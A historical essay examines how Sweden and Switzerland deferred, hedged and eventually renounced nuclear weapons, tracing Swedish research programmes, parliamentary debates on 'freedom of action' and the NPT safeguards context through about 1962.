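# Deferral and hedging as a route to giving up strategic weapons: Sweden, Switzerland and later cases

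## The nuclear options that Sweden and Switzerland opened, 1945–1955

Sweden and Switzerland both prepared for nuclear weapons during the Cold War but never built any. Both were wealthy democracies that had stayed out of the Second World War and did not join the military alliances that later divided Europe. In August 1945, within two weeks of the first use of the atomic bomb, officers in both countries asked for studies of it. Over the next two decades their governments funded research, looked for uranium and put off deciding whether to build a weapon. Both eventually joined the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), which opened for signature on 1 July 1968, as non-nuclear-weapon states. Sweden signed on 19 August 1968, after working for more than twenty years on a programme that could have produced an arsenal (Thomas Jonter, *Getting rid of the Swedish bomb*, 2019). Switzerland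 signed the following year.

*Sweden and the Bomb* (Jonter, 2001) describes a hypothesis from research on nuclear proliferation that technical ability sooner or later leads a state to seek nuclear weapons, because the economic and psychological obstacles shrink as its nuclear industry grows. Jonter objects that Canada, Italy, Argentina and others reached a fairly advanced level and stopped there. He also concedes that the Swedish case cannot refute the hypothesis, since its defenders can always reply that Sweden may yet build a bomb in some future crisis.

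Postponing the decision gave opponents of the weapon time to organise and engineers time to prepare it. Whether the delay made the weapon easier to give up or mainly kept it within reach depends on what each state did while it waited.

### Deferral, hedging, latent capability and renunciation

Deferral means openly postponing the decision on whether to acquire a weapon. The Swedish parliament did this in July 1958, when it funded research on protection against nuclear attack and left the question of a Swedish weapon for later.

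Hedging is deliberately keeping the ability to acquire a weapon fairly quickly without acquiring it. In February 1962 a study group of officers and experts, preparing a report for the Swedish Supreme Commander, the head of the armed forces, proposed something close to this. It wanted to postpone the final decision until the forces could add nuclear weapons at short notice, and in the meantime to take every step needed for rapid acquisition, including research into the necessary plants. Members of parliament had used delay in 1958 to gain time to think, but the study group wanted to use it to shorten breakout time, the time a state would need to get from its present capability to a first weapon.

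Latent capability, or latency, is the technical means to build a nuclear weapon, whether or not the state intends to build one. Canada has had it for decades. The American political scientist Stephen Meyer, whose *The Dynamics of Nuclear Proliferation* supplied much of Jonter's framework, counted 35 countries with latent capability in 1982, most of which had no plan to build a weapon.

Renunciation is a binding commitment not to acquire a weapon, so simply not having it is not enough. Sweden renounced nuclear weapons in stages. In 1968 parliament decided, in a defence bill, that they were not in the country's interest, but a later parliament could have reversed that decision. Signing the NPT that August made a reversal much harder, and ratification on 9 January 1970 turned the national policy into an obligation to other states.

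These conditions can overlap. In the early 1960s Sweden had latent capability, its parliament was deferring a decision on nuclear weapons, and some of its officers wanted to hedge. After 1970 Sweden had renounced the weapons but still had most of the engineers and the reactors.

### The fissile material, and what the NPT does about it

A nuclear weapon needs fissile material, whose atoms can split in a self-sustaining chain reaction. In practice this means uranium-235 or plutonium. Less than one per cent of natural uranium is uranium-235, and separating it from the nearly identical uranium-238 (enrichment) takes a large and costly plant. Plutonium hardly occurs in nature. It forms inside a reactor as uranium-238 absorbs neutrons, and a chemical plant must then extract it from the highly radioactive spent fuel (reprocessing). The general physics was public almost from the start, but obtaining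 the material was the hard part and remained so. Swedish scientists were already discussing the Smyth report, the American government's published account of its atomic bomb project, at a conference in October 1945.

Each of these plants also has a civil use. Many power reactors run on slightly enriched uranium. Reactors inevitably make some plutonium, which reprocessing can recover for use as fuel. A country can therefore build much of what a weapons programme requires while genuinely pursuing electricity. Plutonium from a reactor run for cheap power is poorly suited to weapons, and running the reactor differently costs money. But a government that wants to keep a military option open can do so much more cheaply within a civil programme.

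The NPT deals with this overlap by treating nuclear weapons and the civilian nuclear industry separately. A non-nuclear member promises not to make or otherwise acquire nuclear weapons and not to seek help in making them. It also agrees to place all its nuclear material in peaceful use under International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) safeguards. Enrichment and reprocessing remain lawful under IAEA inspection, and the treaty affirms a right to peaceful nuclear energy. A member may withdraw with three months' notice if it judges that extraordinary events have put its supreme interests at risk. A state can therefore renounce nuclear weapons completely and keep much of its latent capability to build them.

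Under safeguards, a state reports how much nuclear material it holds and where. Inspectors compare the reports with their own measurements and use seals and cameras to monitor the material between visits. They have no power to prevent a diversion, so they aim to detect one early enough for other governments to react. Sweden ratified the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1970, entered a three-way agreement with the United States and the IAEA in 1972, and came under full IAEA safeguards only in 1975.

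In 1998 Sweden signed an Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors wider access to sites and lets them take environmental samples. The protocol is also the reason historians know so much about the Swedish programme. The Swedish Nuclear Power Inspectorate went beyond what the protocol required and commissioned Jonter to search the archives, so that it could show the IAEA that all weapons work had stopped. The Inspectorate therefore had an interest in what Jonter found. But Jonter's main finding about the early years, that Sweden had the ability to start a weapons programme sooner than scholars had thought, was not one a government was likely to want.

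### Sweden: a weapon inside a civil programme

On 17 August 1945, the Supreme Commander's representative on the council of the Swedish National Defence Research Establishment (FOA) asked for an account of what was known about the atomic bomb. FOA was then four and a half months old. The same day, the Supreme Commander applied to the government for research money without mentioning nuclear weapons, and parliament approved the 1.6 million kronor he requested. By the following summer, 27 researchers in FOA's physics department and another 27 outside it were working on the subject.

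Much of this work concerned the effects of the bomb and how to protect people against them. But from the beginning FOA's staff also asked how Sweden might make one, and in December 1945 the head of its chemistry department, Gustaf Ljunggren, proposed the plan that shaped the next twenty years. The Americans had got civil nuclear energy as a by-product of their weapons programme. Ljunggren suggested that Sweden make energy the main aim and get plutonium for weapons as a by-product.

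Sweden pursued this through AB Atomenergi, a company founded in 1947 to develop civil nuclear energy. The state owned four-sevenths of it, and 24 firms, mostly in energy, mining, steel and engineering, owned the rest. In a later report on the company, Jonter attributes its choice of technology to Sweden's large deposits of low-grade uranium in shale, tight US restrictions on nuclear exports at the time, and the apparent expense of an enrichment plant. The company chose reactors that use heavy water to slow the neutrons, because they can run on natural uranium. Energy independence was reason enough for this choice, but the reactors also promised plutonium from Swedish ore, free of any foreign supplier's conditions.

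FOA and AB Atomenergi formalised their co-operation on 28 December 1949. FOA would take charge of the weapon itself and of research into its effects. The company would handle the uranium, the reactors and the reprocessing plant, and would put its resources at FOA's disposal in a serious military situation. FOA's departments had entered the negotiations holding that the joint work should cover the design of nuclear weapons whether or not government and parliament ever decided to produce them. The researchers had arranged their work so that it did not depend on a political decision, years before any politician spoke of postponing one.

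The journalist Christer Larsson claimed in the 1980s that military aims had steered Sweden's civil nuclear programme. Olof Forssberg, a Defence Department lawyer whom the government then appointed to investigate, concluded that the military plans had had to adapt to the civil ones. Jonter mostly sides with Forssberg on the early years, and his evidence is fairly convincing. In July 1950 most of FOA's nuclear physicists moved to the company. In April 1955 FOA proposed a closer partnership in nuclear chemistry, with a contact group and a twelve-point plan for plutonium research, but the company, whose engineers wanted to produce electricity and heat, responded coolly. Both organisations separated tiny amounts of plutonium in the mid-1950s without knowing how far the other had come. FOA was also short of money. For 1952/53 it asked for an extra 2.4 million kronor for research and received half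 a million. Jonter adds that the two organisations' projects up to 1952 were to some extent meant for both peaceful and military purposes, so Larsson's claim had some basis.

FOA studied a possible Swedish bomb in the same years. The first study took three months and was ready in the spring of 1948. It favored plutonium over uranium-235 and estimated that the work would cost 450 million kronor and take eight years, probably longer. Because of American secrecy, the researchers had little information.

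Sigvard Eklund, a former FOA physicist who by then headed research at AB Atomenergi, wrote the second study in 1953. He thought a first reactor for weapons plutonium could be ready by 1960 if work began in the 1954/55 budget year. The government's atomic advisers and the company's representatives reviewed his study in secret. They worried, among other things, about how the rest of society would fare if the project absorbed too many of the country's few scientists. According to Jonter, the outcome was a recommendation to delay the military programme for a few years while work on nuclear energy continued as before. This seems to be the first time anyone in the Swedish programme recommended postponement, and the reasons were practical. Nobody was yet arguing about morality or disarmament, because hardly anybody outside a small circle of politicians, officers and scientists knew of the plans.

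Torsten Magnusson, the head of FOA's physics department, finished the third study in November 1955. He had better information than his predecessors because the United States had released much secret material that summer at a conference in Geneva, part of its "Atoms for Peace" programme of nuclear aid to friendly countries. Magnusson concluded that plutonium remained the cheaper route and that Sweden could have weapons in eight to ten years, or perhaps two years sooner with a greater effort. He also pointed out that the choice was easy to undo, since most of the spending, the plants and the experience would serve the civil programme if Sweden decided against the bomb, and plutonium set aside for weapons could "at any time be used for reactor purposes".

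Ljunggren's design put the weapons option inside the civil programme, which made it cheap to keep and so favoured hedging. The option was also cheap to drop, because there would be no weapons industry to write off. However, the military option could advance no faster than the civil reactors did, a weakness that would show in the 1960s.

### When Sweden reached latent capability

Meyer dated Swedish latent capability to 1957. Jonter puts it at 1955. To judge between them one has to know what they were dating.

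Meyer defines a state as having a nuclear weapons programme once it has started work aimed at producing an average of at least one device a year over several years. A state has latent capability once it is able to carry out such a programme. Meyer judged this from resources including uranium deposits and mining experience, steel, cement, electricity, engineers, physicists and capital, most of which are found in an ordinary industrial economy. He estimated that a state with no nuclear infrastructure would need up to six years to make its first weapon, one with a modest infrastructure two to three years, and one with an advanced infrastructure at most two years.

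Jonter bases his case for 1955 on FOA's declassified files. Meyer had not examined Sweden himself and took his date from a 1972 dissertation by Jerome Garris, who had worked from open publications. According to the files, by the end of 1955 FOA considered a Swedish weapon technically possible if Sweden had access to plutonium, and knew which steps production would involve and roughly what they would cost. Sweden also had uranium, trained people and a research reactor that had been working since 1954.

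Jonter raises the main objections to his argument himself. Magnusson's fastest estimate was about six years, the same as Meyer's figure for a state starting from nothing, and later work showed that the 1955 estimates were too optimistic. Jonter answers that Sweden knew far more than a beginner, and that a decision to build in 1955 would have brought in the effort needed to solve the remaining problems.

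The first half of that answer is stronger than the second. The files show that Swedish scientists knew more by 1955 than open sources suggested, and Garris could not have seen this. But "given access to plutonium" is a very large condition, because the difficulty was getting plutonium. The reactor of 1954 was mainly a training facility, the company had separated plutonium only in milligrams, and Sweden never built a reprocessing plant. In 1955 Sweden was able to begin work on a bomb, which satisfies Meyer's loose definition, but it was not close to having one.

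Jonter rates Swedish capability in 1965 as advanced, meaning two years or less from a first weapon. That looks generous, because Meyer's advanced category requires either an enrichment plant or a plutonium-producing reactor with some means of reprocessing, and Jonter acknowledges that the reprocessing plants were still only planned. Even so, Swedish capability clearly grew considerably while politicians were putting off the decision. If the 1955 date is right, Sweden was already capable of starting a programme when Prime Minister Tage Erlander first persuaded his party's leadership to wait, in February 1956.

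### Switzerland: a commission and ten tonnes of uranium

The Swiss began two days before the Swedes, on 15 August 1945, when Colonel Hans Frick wrote to Karl Kobelt, the minister in charge of the Federal Military Department, asking for an immediate study of whether Switzerland could use atomic weapons in its defence. *Neutralité et sécurité*, by the historian Mauro Cerutti, traces what followed through the published Swiss diplomatic documents. In November the Federal Council, the seven-member Swiss government, authorised a study commission for atomic energy made up of scientists and army representatives and chaired by Paul Scherrer, a physicist at the federal institute of technology in Zurich. On 5 February 1946 Kobelt signed secret directives telling the commission to study military uses of atomic energy.

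Its first problem was getting uranium. Sweden could plan to mine its own, but the Swiss government looked abroad, often through Scherrer's international contacts. In April 1946 Professor Stueckelberg, a member of the commission, wrote to King Leopold III of the Belgians, then living in Geneva, to ask for help in obtaining a delivery. The government tried China in 1947, and later South Africa. In September 1954 Switzerland finally signed a contract with Belgium for 10 tonnes of uranium from Katanga, in the Belgian Congo. Half of it later went to the army.

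Britain and the United States had approved the sale, an awkward start for a country that thought of the bomb as a guarantee of independence. The material was natural uranium, so Switzerland would have needed either reactors and a reprocessing plant or an enrichment plant to get fissile material for a weapon from it.

Swiss officials saw the link between civil and military work much as Ljunggren had. In 1956 Paul Chaudet, head of the Military Department since the previous year, told his colleagues that the army had every interest in a Swiss atomic industry as soon as possible, because in Switzerland, unlike in the great powers, military use depended closely on civil progress. But the Swiss were well behind. By the mid-1950s Sweden had an industrial company, a reactor and three studies of a bomb with cost estimates. Switzerland had a commission and a stock of uranium, and its government would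 go on appointing study bodies for many years. The comparison is a little unfair to the Swiss, because Jonter worked from the laboratories' own archives, while Cerutti relied mainly on diplomatic papers, which record purchases better than research.

### Neutrality as an argument on both sides

Neutrality gave both countries a reason to want the bomb, because they had promised to defend themselves, while NATO members could hope for American protection. The Swedish Supreme Commander, Nils Swedlund, made this case publicly in 1954, when he called for nuclear weapons to defend Sweden's non-alignment.

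The Swiss version was a legal argument that went further. Rudolf Bindschedler, the head of the foreign ministry's legal service, contributed a chapter on neutrality to a study that the Military Department sent to the government in 1958. He argued that a neutral state had the right, and even the duty, to procure atomic weapons if these were the only effective means of defending its territory. He saw no legal difference between them and other modern arms. The study also argued that a Switzerland without nuclear weapons would be a military vacuum in the middle of Europe, and that an attacker from the East would strike at the weakest place.

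Friedrich Traugott Wahlen, a member of the upper house of parliament who later became foreign minister, had said nearly the reverse in October 1946. He warned that every atomic bomb on Swiss soil would be a magnet for surprise attack, and said that Switzerland of all countries ought to take the first step towards outlawing the military use of atomic energy. The vacuum and magnet arguments differ over whether a planner in Moscow would leave a small nuclear-armed neutral alone or destroy its weapons first. Nobody in Sweden or Switzerland could test the answer, which helps to explain why the debate went on for so long.

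A second disagreement concerned what neutrality is for. Bindschedler treated it as a set of rights and duties in international law, and on that ground he may well have been correct. But neutrality is also a reputation, and it protects a country only as long as the great powers believe in it. When the Federal Council declared in July 1958 that the army should have the most effective weapons, including atomic weapons, the Soviet leader Anastas Mikoyan told the Swiss ambassador in Moscow that this was the end of Swiss neutrality. The Soviet news agency Tass repeated the charge in August. Cerutti thinks the government had failed to see that buying nuclear weapons would affect a neutral's standing abroad very differently from buying other arms. The Swiss government replied through the press that it had only stated a principle and had not made a final decision to acquire such weapons.

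## Sweden postpones its decision, 1954–1960

### The Supreme Commander asks in public

In 1952 the air force commander, Bengt Nordenskiöld, became the first senior Swedish officer to call publicly for nuclear weapons. Two years later Swedlund, the Supreme Commander, made the call official in a ten-year plan for the armed forces, which he presented on 27 October 1954, according to the government's defence bill (Kungl. Maj:t, 1955). Swedlund had reason to think Sweden could build them, since that April Magnusson, FOA's head of physics, had told the defence command that the country would sooner or later have to consider seriously making atomic bombs.

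The military case for Swedish nuclear weapons depended on how long Sweden could hold out alone. According to *Had There Been a War* (1994), the report of the Commission on Neutrality Policy, a government inquiry into Sweden's secret military contacts with the West, Swedlund thought Sweden could not hold off a great power for long without outside help. The only help he expected to come quickly was Western strategic bombing. Defence Ministry officials later listed the direct help the West might give, including nuclear air strikes on an invasion fleet while it assembled, which Sweden could have made itself if it had its own nuclear weapons. The officials thought such help unlikely in the opening phase of a major war.

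After Swedlund published his view, the parties had to decide where they stood. In 1955 the Conservatives were in favour, the Liberals were fairly sympathetic but uncommitted, and the Centre Party had no position. The governing Social Democrats were divided. The government referred Swedlund's plan to a Defence Committee led by the defence minister, with members from the four largest parties.

### Erlander's two reasons for waiting

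The government did not discuss nuclear weapons at its own meetings until November 1955, and the Social Democratic party board took them up in February 1956. Prime Minister Erlander wanted his party to agree before he negotiated with the Liberals and Conservatives, and he would have preferred no open debate. He had studied some physics and still read scientific papers, so he could follow the technical arguments better than most heads of government. Before the board met, he talked to leading party colleagues on both sides and then wrote a proposal that he hoped both could accept.

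He proposed to wait, and gave two reasons. The government did not yet know enough about the technical requirements of producing nuclear weapons. A Swedish decision to build them would also complicate the disarmament negotiations between the United States and the Soviet Union, and might encourage other countries to follow.

Jonter describes a heated meeting at which Inga Thorsson, leader of the party's women's federation, declared that her organisation would publicly oppose the weapon. She and the cabinet minister Ulla Lindström walked out in protest, and the rest of the board agreed to postpone the decision until 1958. Approving the weapon would have driven out the party's pacifist wing, while rejecting it would have been a defeat for colleagues who wanted it and would have exposed the party to Conservative attacks on defence. Both camps could accept a delay without changing their minds.

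Erlander's first reason fits poorly with what FOA believed at the time. Less than three months before the board met, Magnusson had finished FOA's third study of a Swedish bomb. He estimated that making three weapons a year would require an investment of 250 million kronor and a staff of 600 to 700. He also wanted several things to start at once, including more research on weapon design and more uranium production. FOA thought it knew enough to begin and expected to learn the rest along the way.

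Erlander still had a case for postponing the decision, because the estimates kept changing. In 1953 Eklund thought that reactors for three to five weapons a year would need an initial 10 to 40 tonnes of uranium. A year later Magnusson told the defence command it would take 100 to 160 tonnes, and in late 1955 he put the figure for five weapons at 70 to 100. In the summer of 1955 FOA lowered its estimate of the plutonium needed for each weapon from at least 10 kilograms to 6. It was also unclear whether Sweden would have to make the weapon itself. According to Strålsäkerhetsmyndigheten's *Sverige, USA och kärnenergin*, a history of Swedish-American nuclear relations, Swedish officials realised in the mid-1950s that home production would cost far more than they had thought, and began to explore buying from the United States, although American law ruled out a sale.

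The claim that the government did not know what a bomb would cost was fair in early 1956 but less so in 1958, when FOA had a programme with a budget, a staff and a timetable.

### Two programmes and one bill, 1958

In May 1957 Swedlund asked FOA for another study by August, because a political decision was coming. He was also finishing a new plan for the armed forces that proposed acquiring nuclear weapons immediately. Gerner, in *The Swedish Defense Doctrine in the Postwar Era*, cites the political scientist Jerome Garris, who remarked that this plan, written at the height of the debate, devoted little more than two pages to the weapons.

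FOA's work led to two research plans dated 4 July 1958, a device programme in case Sweden decided to build nuclear weapons and a protection programme in case it decided not to. Under the device programme, if the government gave the order in July 1959, FOA expected to have 10 kilograms of weapons plutonium in 1965 and a prototype in 1966, with a staff of 395 and a budget of about 120 million kronor over 1959–65. The protection programme was meant to work out how an enemy would use nuclear weapons, so that Sweden could choose suitable tactics, equipment and fortifications. It needed 283 people and about 100 million kronor, and also included making plutonium, though not necessarily of weapons quality.

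The two plans were more alike than their names suggest. FOA estimated that the research needed if Sweden decided against weapons would cost five-sixths as much as the device programme and employ more than two-thirds as many people. The device programme's budget can hardly have covered the reactors, given Magnusson's figure of 250 million, so a real weapons programme would have cost much more. But for the next few years the laboratories would look much the same under either plan.

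Jonter presents the July vote as parliament's choice between the two programmes, which is right in substance, but the government had already decided to wait. Members of parliament were submitting motions on its defence bill in April, ten weeks before FOA finished the two plans. The Defence Committee had recommended that parliament take no position yet, and the defence minister agreed. He wrote that the technical conditions allowed some postponement, and that the new research money was not for research aimed directly at building nuclear weapons.

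In 1956 Erlander had told his party board that the government knew too little to decide, but the minister now told parliament that there was time to spare. Jonter describes the bill as making both arguments, that research had not reached the level a decision required and that the technical level left room to wait. More research would end the first excuse, but the second would last as long as the plutonium was some years away.

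Parliament passed the bill in July 1958. The Liberals and the Centre Party agreed that a decision would be premature. The Conservatives said they favoured tactical nuclear weapons, meaning small ones for use against invading forces, but did not press for a final decision.

### The party committee and the new directive, 1959–1960

After the vote, FOA still asked for 2.8 million kronor for research on the design of nuclear weapons in the budget year 1959/60, and expected to need about 6 million a year after that. Swedlund said the research would provide an ever firmer technical and economic basis for a future decision. The defence minister turned the request down. Statsutskottet (1959), the parliamentary committee that examined the budget, backed him in May, though fourteen of the thirty members present signed one of two long dissents. Its chairman, Martin Skoglund, signed both the committee's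 report and the Conservative dissent.

Meanwhile Erlander was looking for a position his whole party could accept. In December 1958 he announced a party committee on nuclear weapons, which he chaired and which included members from both sides. It reported a year later, and Jonter considers its report highly influential on what research FOA could do. The committee thought Sweden had until at least the mid-1960s, by when international developments should show whether the country could be safe without nuclear weapons. It saw no need to decide on design research before 1963 at the earliest. Until then, it recommended, research on protection should continue and widen, because no one could draw a clear line between learning how a weapon works and learning how to build one. It wanted the government to set the limits in guidelines and decide doubtful cases itself. The committee ruled out any research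 whose direct aim was to make nuclear weapons.

Gerner, following the historian Wilhelm Agrell, emphasises that boundary more than the breathing space. By agreeing only to research on defence against nuclear weapons, the committee had ruled out any decision to openly start a weapons programme.

For 1960/61 FOA asked for 5.6 million kronor to prepare for designing a nuclear weapon. Sven Andersson, the defence minister, refused, arguing that this would depart from the 1958 policy. In the same bill he conceded that the existing definition of protective research was far too narrow and promised a wider one, which came in a directive of 5 May 1960. FOA was to study whatever was relevant to understanding the effects of different types of nuclear weapons, and also "the preconditions for their use in armed combat". Research to provide basic technical and economic information for making and testing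 such weapons remained forbidden.

In 1956 the government said it was waiting because it lacked technical knowledge. In 1959 and again in 1960 it declined to pay for research that would have supplied that knowledge, and then it prohibited the research by name. If FOA followed the directive strictly, the government could go on citing its lack of knowledge indefinitely. The next section covers how far FOA complied.

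### What each side got out of the formula

By 1960 the policy, which Swedes called freedom of action (*handlingsfrihet*), had settled into a pattern. The government gave a reason to wait and a rough date for revisiting the question, and it limited research while continuing to fund it.

The reason suited the government because ministers could defend it without saying whether Sweden should have a bomb. Erlander, who was starting to have private doubts by 1957, did not have to reveal them. Supporters could accept the technical half, since a lack of knowledge called for more research. Opponents gained more from the disarmament half, which tied the Swedish decision to international negotiations in which their strongest ally in the cabinet, the foreign minister Östen Undén, had a part. Sweden took a seat on the UN Security Council in January 1957 and proposed a moratorium on nuclear tests the same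 month. Every further initiative of this kind made it more awkward for Sweden to build a weapon, though nobody had to acknowledge this at home.

The date of review moved each time it came near. In 1956 the review was set for 1958, in 1958 the government spoke of the early 1960s, and in 1959 the party committee named 1963 for design research and the mid-1960s for the weapon itself. Setting a date reassured supporters that the matter was still open, but it also gave opponents more time to organise. In 1958, 21 writers, academics and church leaders signed the petition that led to the Action Network Against Swedish Nuclear Weapons, which sent well-known speakers around the country. The policy did not specify what would happen if the parties still disagreed when the date arrived. In practice they postponed again, which over time favoured those who were content to have no weapon.

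The limit on research was the most contested part and also the vaguest. Opponents could hold ministers to its wording, while supporters could point out that it banned only research aimed *directly* at a weapon. Forssberg, in his review of the programme for the government, read the 1958 decision this way: FOA could do any work it needed to understand the effects of nuclear weapons, even if the results would also help a designer. Jonter agrees that parliament never imposed an absolute ban, but notes that the protection programme had a firmer rule against researchers using weapons-grade plutonium. The government gained most from the vagueness because after 1959 it decided the doubtful cases itself, and these included most of the interesting ones.

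The increase in funding made the arrangement acceptable to FOA. Its research appropriation rose from 17 million kronor in 1958/59 to 23.6 million the next year, an increase of nearly 40 per cent, although the same budget refused the 2.8 million for weapon design. FOA had asked for an increase of 9.84 million in all, so it received 6.6 million of the roughly 7 million it wanted for other work. Some of the increase went to missiles and electronics rather than nuclear research, but the teams stayed together and grew. Opponents found it hard to object to research on shelters and fallout, and the Conservatives could support a defence settlement that left the question open.

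### Why waiting looked cheap

The government's best argument was that the reactors that were to make the plutonium would take years whatever parliament decided. If scientists could do the rest of the work in the meantime, postponing the political decision would delay a Swedish weapon little or not at all. The majority in Statsutskottet made almost exactly this argument in 1959, saying that a certain postponement was possible without appreciably affecting the date of a weapon.

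The plans in FOA's archive, as Jonter reports them, give the dates on which such an argument depends.

| Plan | Written | Weapons plutonium | Time away |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eklund's study | March 1953 | First reactor ready by 1960 | About 7 years |
| Work programme by Jan Rydberg, FOA's head of nuclear chemistry | January 1955 | Production from 1960/61 | 5 to 6 years |
| FOA study for Swedlund | August 1957 | 10 kg needed by 1963 | About 6 years |
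| AB Atomenergi's reactor report | January 1958 | Production from 1965 | About 7 years |
| Device programme | July 1958 | 10 kg in 1965 | About 7 years |

The vote of July 1958 caused almost no delay to the last two plans. The device programme assumed a go-ahead in July 1959, so parliament could wait a year without setting it back. The party committee used the same reasoning to conclude that the decision could wait until 1963, because design research proper would need laboratory experiments with weapons-grade plutonium, and the timing of those depended largely on the growth of the civil programme.

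That is sound as far as it goes, but it has two weaknesses. One is that the device programme had allowed about six years between the go-ahead and the first 10 kilograms of plutonium, and a decision in 1963 would leave two. FOA's 1957 study shows how those years were to be used. It called for gram quantities of plutonium immediately, for learning to handle the metal, and the government let FOA acquire 10 grams from abroad in November 1957. From the middle of 1961 it called for half a kilogram a week, of lower purity, for an experimental factory, and only then for weapons-grade material. Much of the work therefore had to come before the weapons-grade plutonium, and leaving it until the end would mean either losing time or doing the work under another name.

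The other weakness is that Sweden could wait without a setback only if somebody was meanwhile building a reactor to produce the plutonium. In January 1958 AB Atomenergi advised against a reactor for both civil and weapons use, because weapons plutonium requires frequent changes of fuel and a dual-purpose design brought further technical problems. It recommended a reactor built solely to produce weapons plutonium, which would use 60 to 70 tonnes of uranium a year. A company developing heat and electricity had no reason to build one without a government order, and the civil programme had its own priorities. In April 1956, two months after the party board had met, the government presented an atomic energy bill, Kungl. Maj:t (1956), that proposed no state monopoly, so private firms and municipalities could also own and run reactors. Statsutskottet (1958) recorded that the responsible minister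 rated R3 above another planned heating reactor because it would also generate electricity and run at a higher temperature, and so teach the engineers more.

The plutonium was always some five to seven years away. Between 1953 and 1958 the expected date slipped by five years. Most of this slippage had little to do with the 1958 vote, which came at the end of it. But while Sweden waited for a plant it had not ordered, it could truthfully say that postponing the decision caused no delay. In its annual report for 1959/60, FOA wrote that it could not make up the delays caused by its dependence on the civil programme, and that it expected more.

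### A disguised yes, or a disguised no

Contemporaries on both sides thought the formula was a trick, and they disagreed about whom it was meant to fool.

Thorsson (1958) put the opponents' case in *Motioner i Andra kammaren, nr 546 år 1958*, a motion that more than thirty other members signed. They could not accept nuclear weapons under any circumstances, but they accepted a postponement because opinion was divided and forcing a decision would be wrong. Their condition was that the postponement be real in every respect, leaving the nuclear question exactly where it stood. FOA was not to aim its research at weapon design, directly or indirectly, or prepare for such research. Thorsson also opposed any decision to buy or build missiles that could carry either a conventional or a nuclear warhead, because they were so expensive that people would later demand the greatest possible damage from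 each one, which in practice meant a nuclear charge.

She had grounds for suspicion, because the minister had told parliament that the details of how FOA would spend the research money belonged in separate papers for the responsible committee, not in the published record. Most members therefore had to judge the limit on research by his assurances. Hagberg (1958), in *Motioner i Andra kammaren, nr 551 år 1958*, more bluntly called the defence bill as a whole the wishes of the military commanders with some modifications.

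Conservatives disagreed. In their dissent in Statsutskottet in May 1959, they accepted that the decision on the weapon itself could stay open for now. But they argued that Sweden could do without tactical nuclear weapons only if the great powers soon agreed on general disarmament with effective controls. They thought the chance of that very small, and that it was wrong to delay a Swedish decision for it. They wanted to take the 2.8 million for design research from the air force's missile budget and to avoid needless delay in Swedish production of uranium and heavy water. A Conservative motion in the upper house, Första kammaren (1959), argued that buying missiles able to carry nuclear warheads would not prejudge the decision and would only increase the country's freedom of action. Thorsson had objected to the same missiles for the opposite reason, and she seems to have been right, since Sweden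 would hardly have bought an expensive missile for its nuclear capability unless it took the nuclear option seriously.

The two sides meant different things by freedom of action. The majority in Statsutskottet refused the design money because granting it would to some extent bind the government and parliament when they came to decide. They took freedom to mean that no earlier step had made it harder to say no to the weapon. The Conservatives replied that the freedom agreed in 1958 would remain real only if the research began in time, because Sweden had no choice to make unless it could build the weapon. The majority's position is deferral, and the Conservatives' is close to hedging. Parliament had voted for "freedom of action" in 1958 without choosing between the two.

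The Liberals and the Centre Party took a middle position. Ten members, in the other dissent, called the proposed research a readiness measure that would leave parliament entirely free to decide. This was close to the Conservative position, but they would not fund the research until the parties had negotiated. They thought there was time for talks because the schedule depended on uranium mining, heavy water, reactors and a separation plant, whose timing nobody could predict exactly. The majority replied that the parties were divided internally as well as from one another, and that talks had hardly any chance of success.

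Some evidence supported each suspicion. Thorsson had asked that nothing change during the wait, but FOA's research budget rose by well over a third in the first year. The Conservatives had warned that Sweden would gradually lose the option, and by the summer of 1960 no one had ordered a reactor for weapons plutonium and FOA was forecasting further delay. The formula let Sweden advance the cheaper half of a weapons programme, knowledge, but left the expensive half, fissile material, to a civil programme with other aims.

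Neither camp rejected the postponement outright. Anna Lisa Lewén-Eliasson, who had signed Thorsson's motion, sat on Statsutskottet in 1959 and did not dissent from its report. The conservative journal Svensk Tidskrift called the postponement serious for the country's defence and thought it rested on a shaky construction that confused the Social Democrats' own supporters. But it also saw a willingness in the party committee's report to prepare research that would allow a decision, within a few years, to manufacture weapons the journal considered indispensable. The Liberals had just taken much the same position on postponement and asked for considerably wider research, and the journal thought the parties might soon agree on defence again.

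## What Swedish protective research contained, 1958–1967

### A limit defined by purpose

Parliament's 1958 ban on research aimed directly at weapon design stayed in force throughout these years. The stricter directive of May 1960, which also covered technical and economic information for production, was renewed once and ran until June 1962.

Both rules defined permitted research by its purpose and named no forbidden subjects or instruments, so the same experiment could be allowed or forbidden depending on why FOA was doing it. The Social Democratic committee of 1959 had already admitted that nobody could draw the line sharply, and the research itself shows why.

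Research on weapon effects was the easiest to justify as protective, because FOA had to know what blast, heat and radiation do before it could advise on shelters. From 1956 it set off conventional charges of up to 36 tonnes at Nausta in northern Sweden to study shock waves. The country's veterinary and agricultural colleges helped with studies of radiation in the environment. The same knowledge could be used to predict what a Swedish nuclear weapon would do to an invading brigade.

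Plutonium chemistry was harder to classify. In 1959 FOA opened a plutonium laboratory at Ursvik, outside Stockholm, and in 1962/63 it began making plutonium metal about a gram at a time. AB Atomenergi was also working on plutonium, but it wanted an oxide to mix into reactor fuel. FOA worked on the metal because a weapon requires that form, as Jonter explains in his report on AB Atomenergi. Officially, FOA studied different types of weapon to judge what an enemy could do with them. Some of its metal was also used for measurements at FR 0, a small research reactor that AB Atomenergi started in 1964 with uranium borrowed from the United States. FOA had supported the reactor partly because it could test weapons calculations there.

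Cost estimates are the clearest case of research that went beyond protection, since building a shelter doesn't require knowing what Swedish plutonium would cost. Jonter accepts that protective research had to cover basic questions about how the weapons work, but doubts that it had to include calculations of what Swedish production would cost. However, the government had justified its first postponement by saying it knew too little about production, so someone had to do these calculations before parliament could decide.

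Sweden would have gained some of the knowledge regardless of the rules. In May 1958 FOA asked permission to plan a series of experiments with fissile material together with AB Atomenergi. The experiments proved largely unnecessary because other countries released the information at a conference in Geneva that year.

### Paper plans for a plutonium industry

In September 1959 FOA asked AB Atomenergi what it would take to produce weapons-grade plutonium from Swedish uranium and "inspection-free" heavy water, whose use no supplier had the right to check. The company answered in 1960 with several reports on costs and staffing. Erik Haeffner, its head of chemistry, thought that 30 people could plan a plutonium factory in nine months and that 90 people could build it in about two and a half years.

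Sweden had meant to get its weapons plutonium as a by-product of civil energy, but the company's comparison of reactors supported its 1958 advice against a dual-purpose reactor. The company also found that heat from such a reactor would cost more than heat from oil. It still studied two civil reactors in 1961. Ågesta would heat a Stockholm suburb, and Marviken was a larger power reactor planned near Norrköping. In January 1962 the engineering firm ASEA concluded that Marviken could not make the required plutonium and a considerable amount of electricity at the same time.

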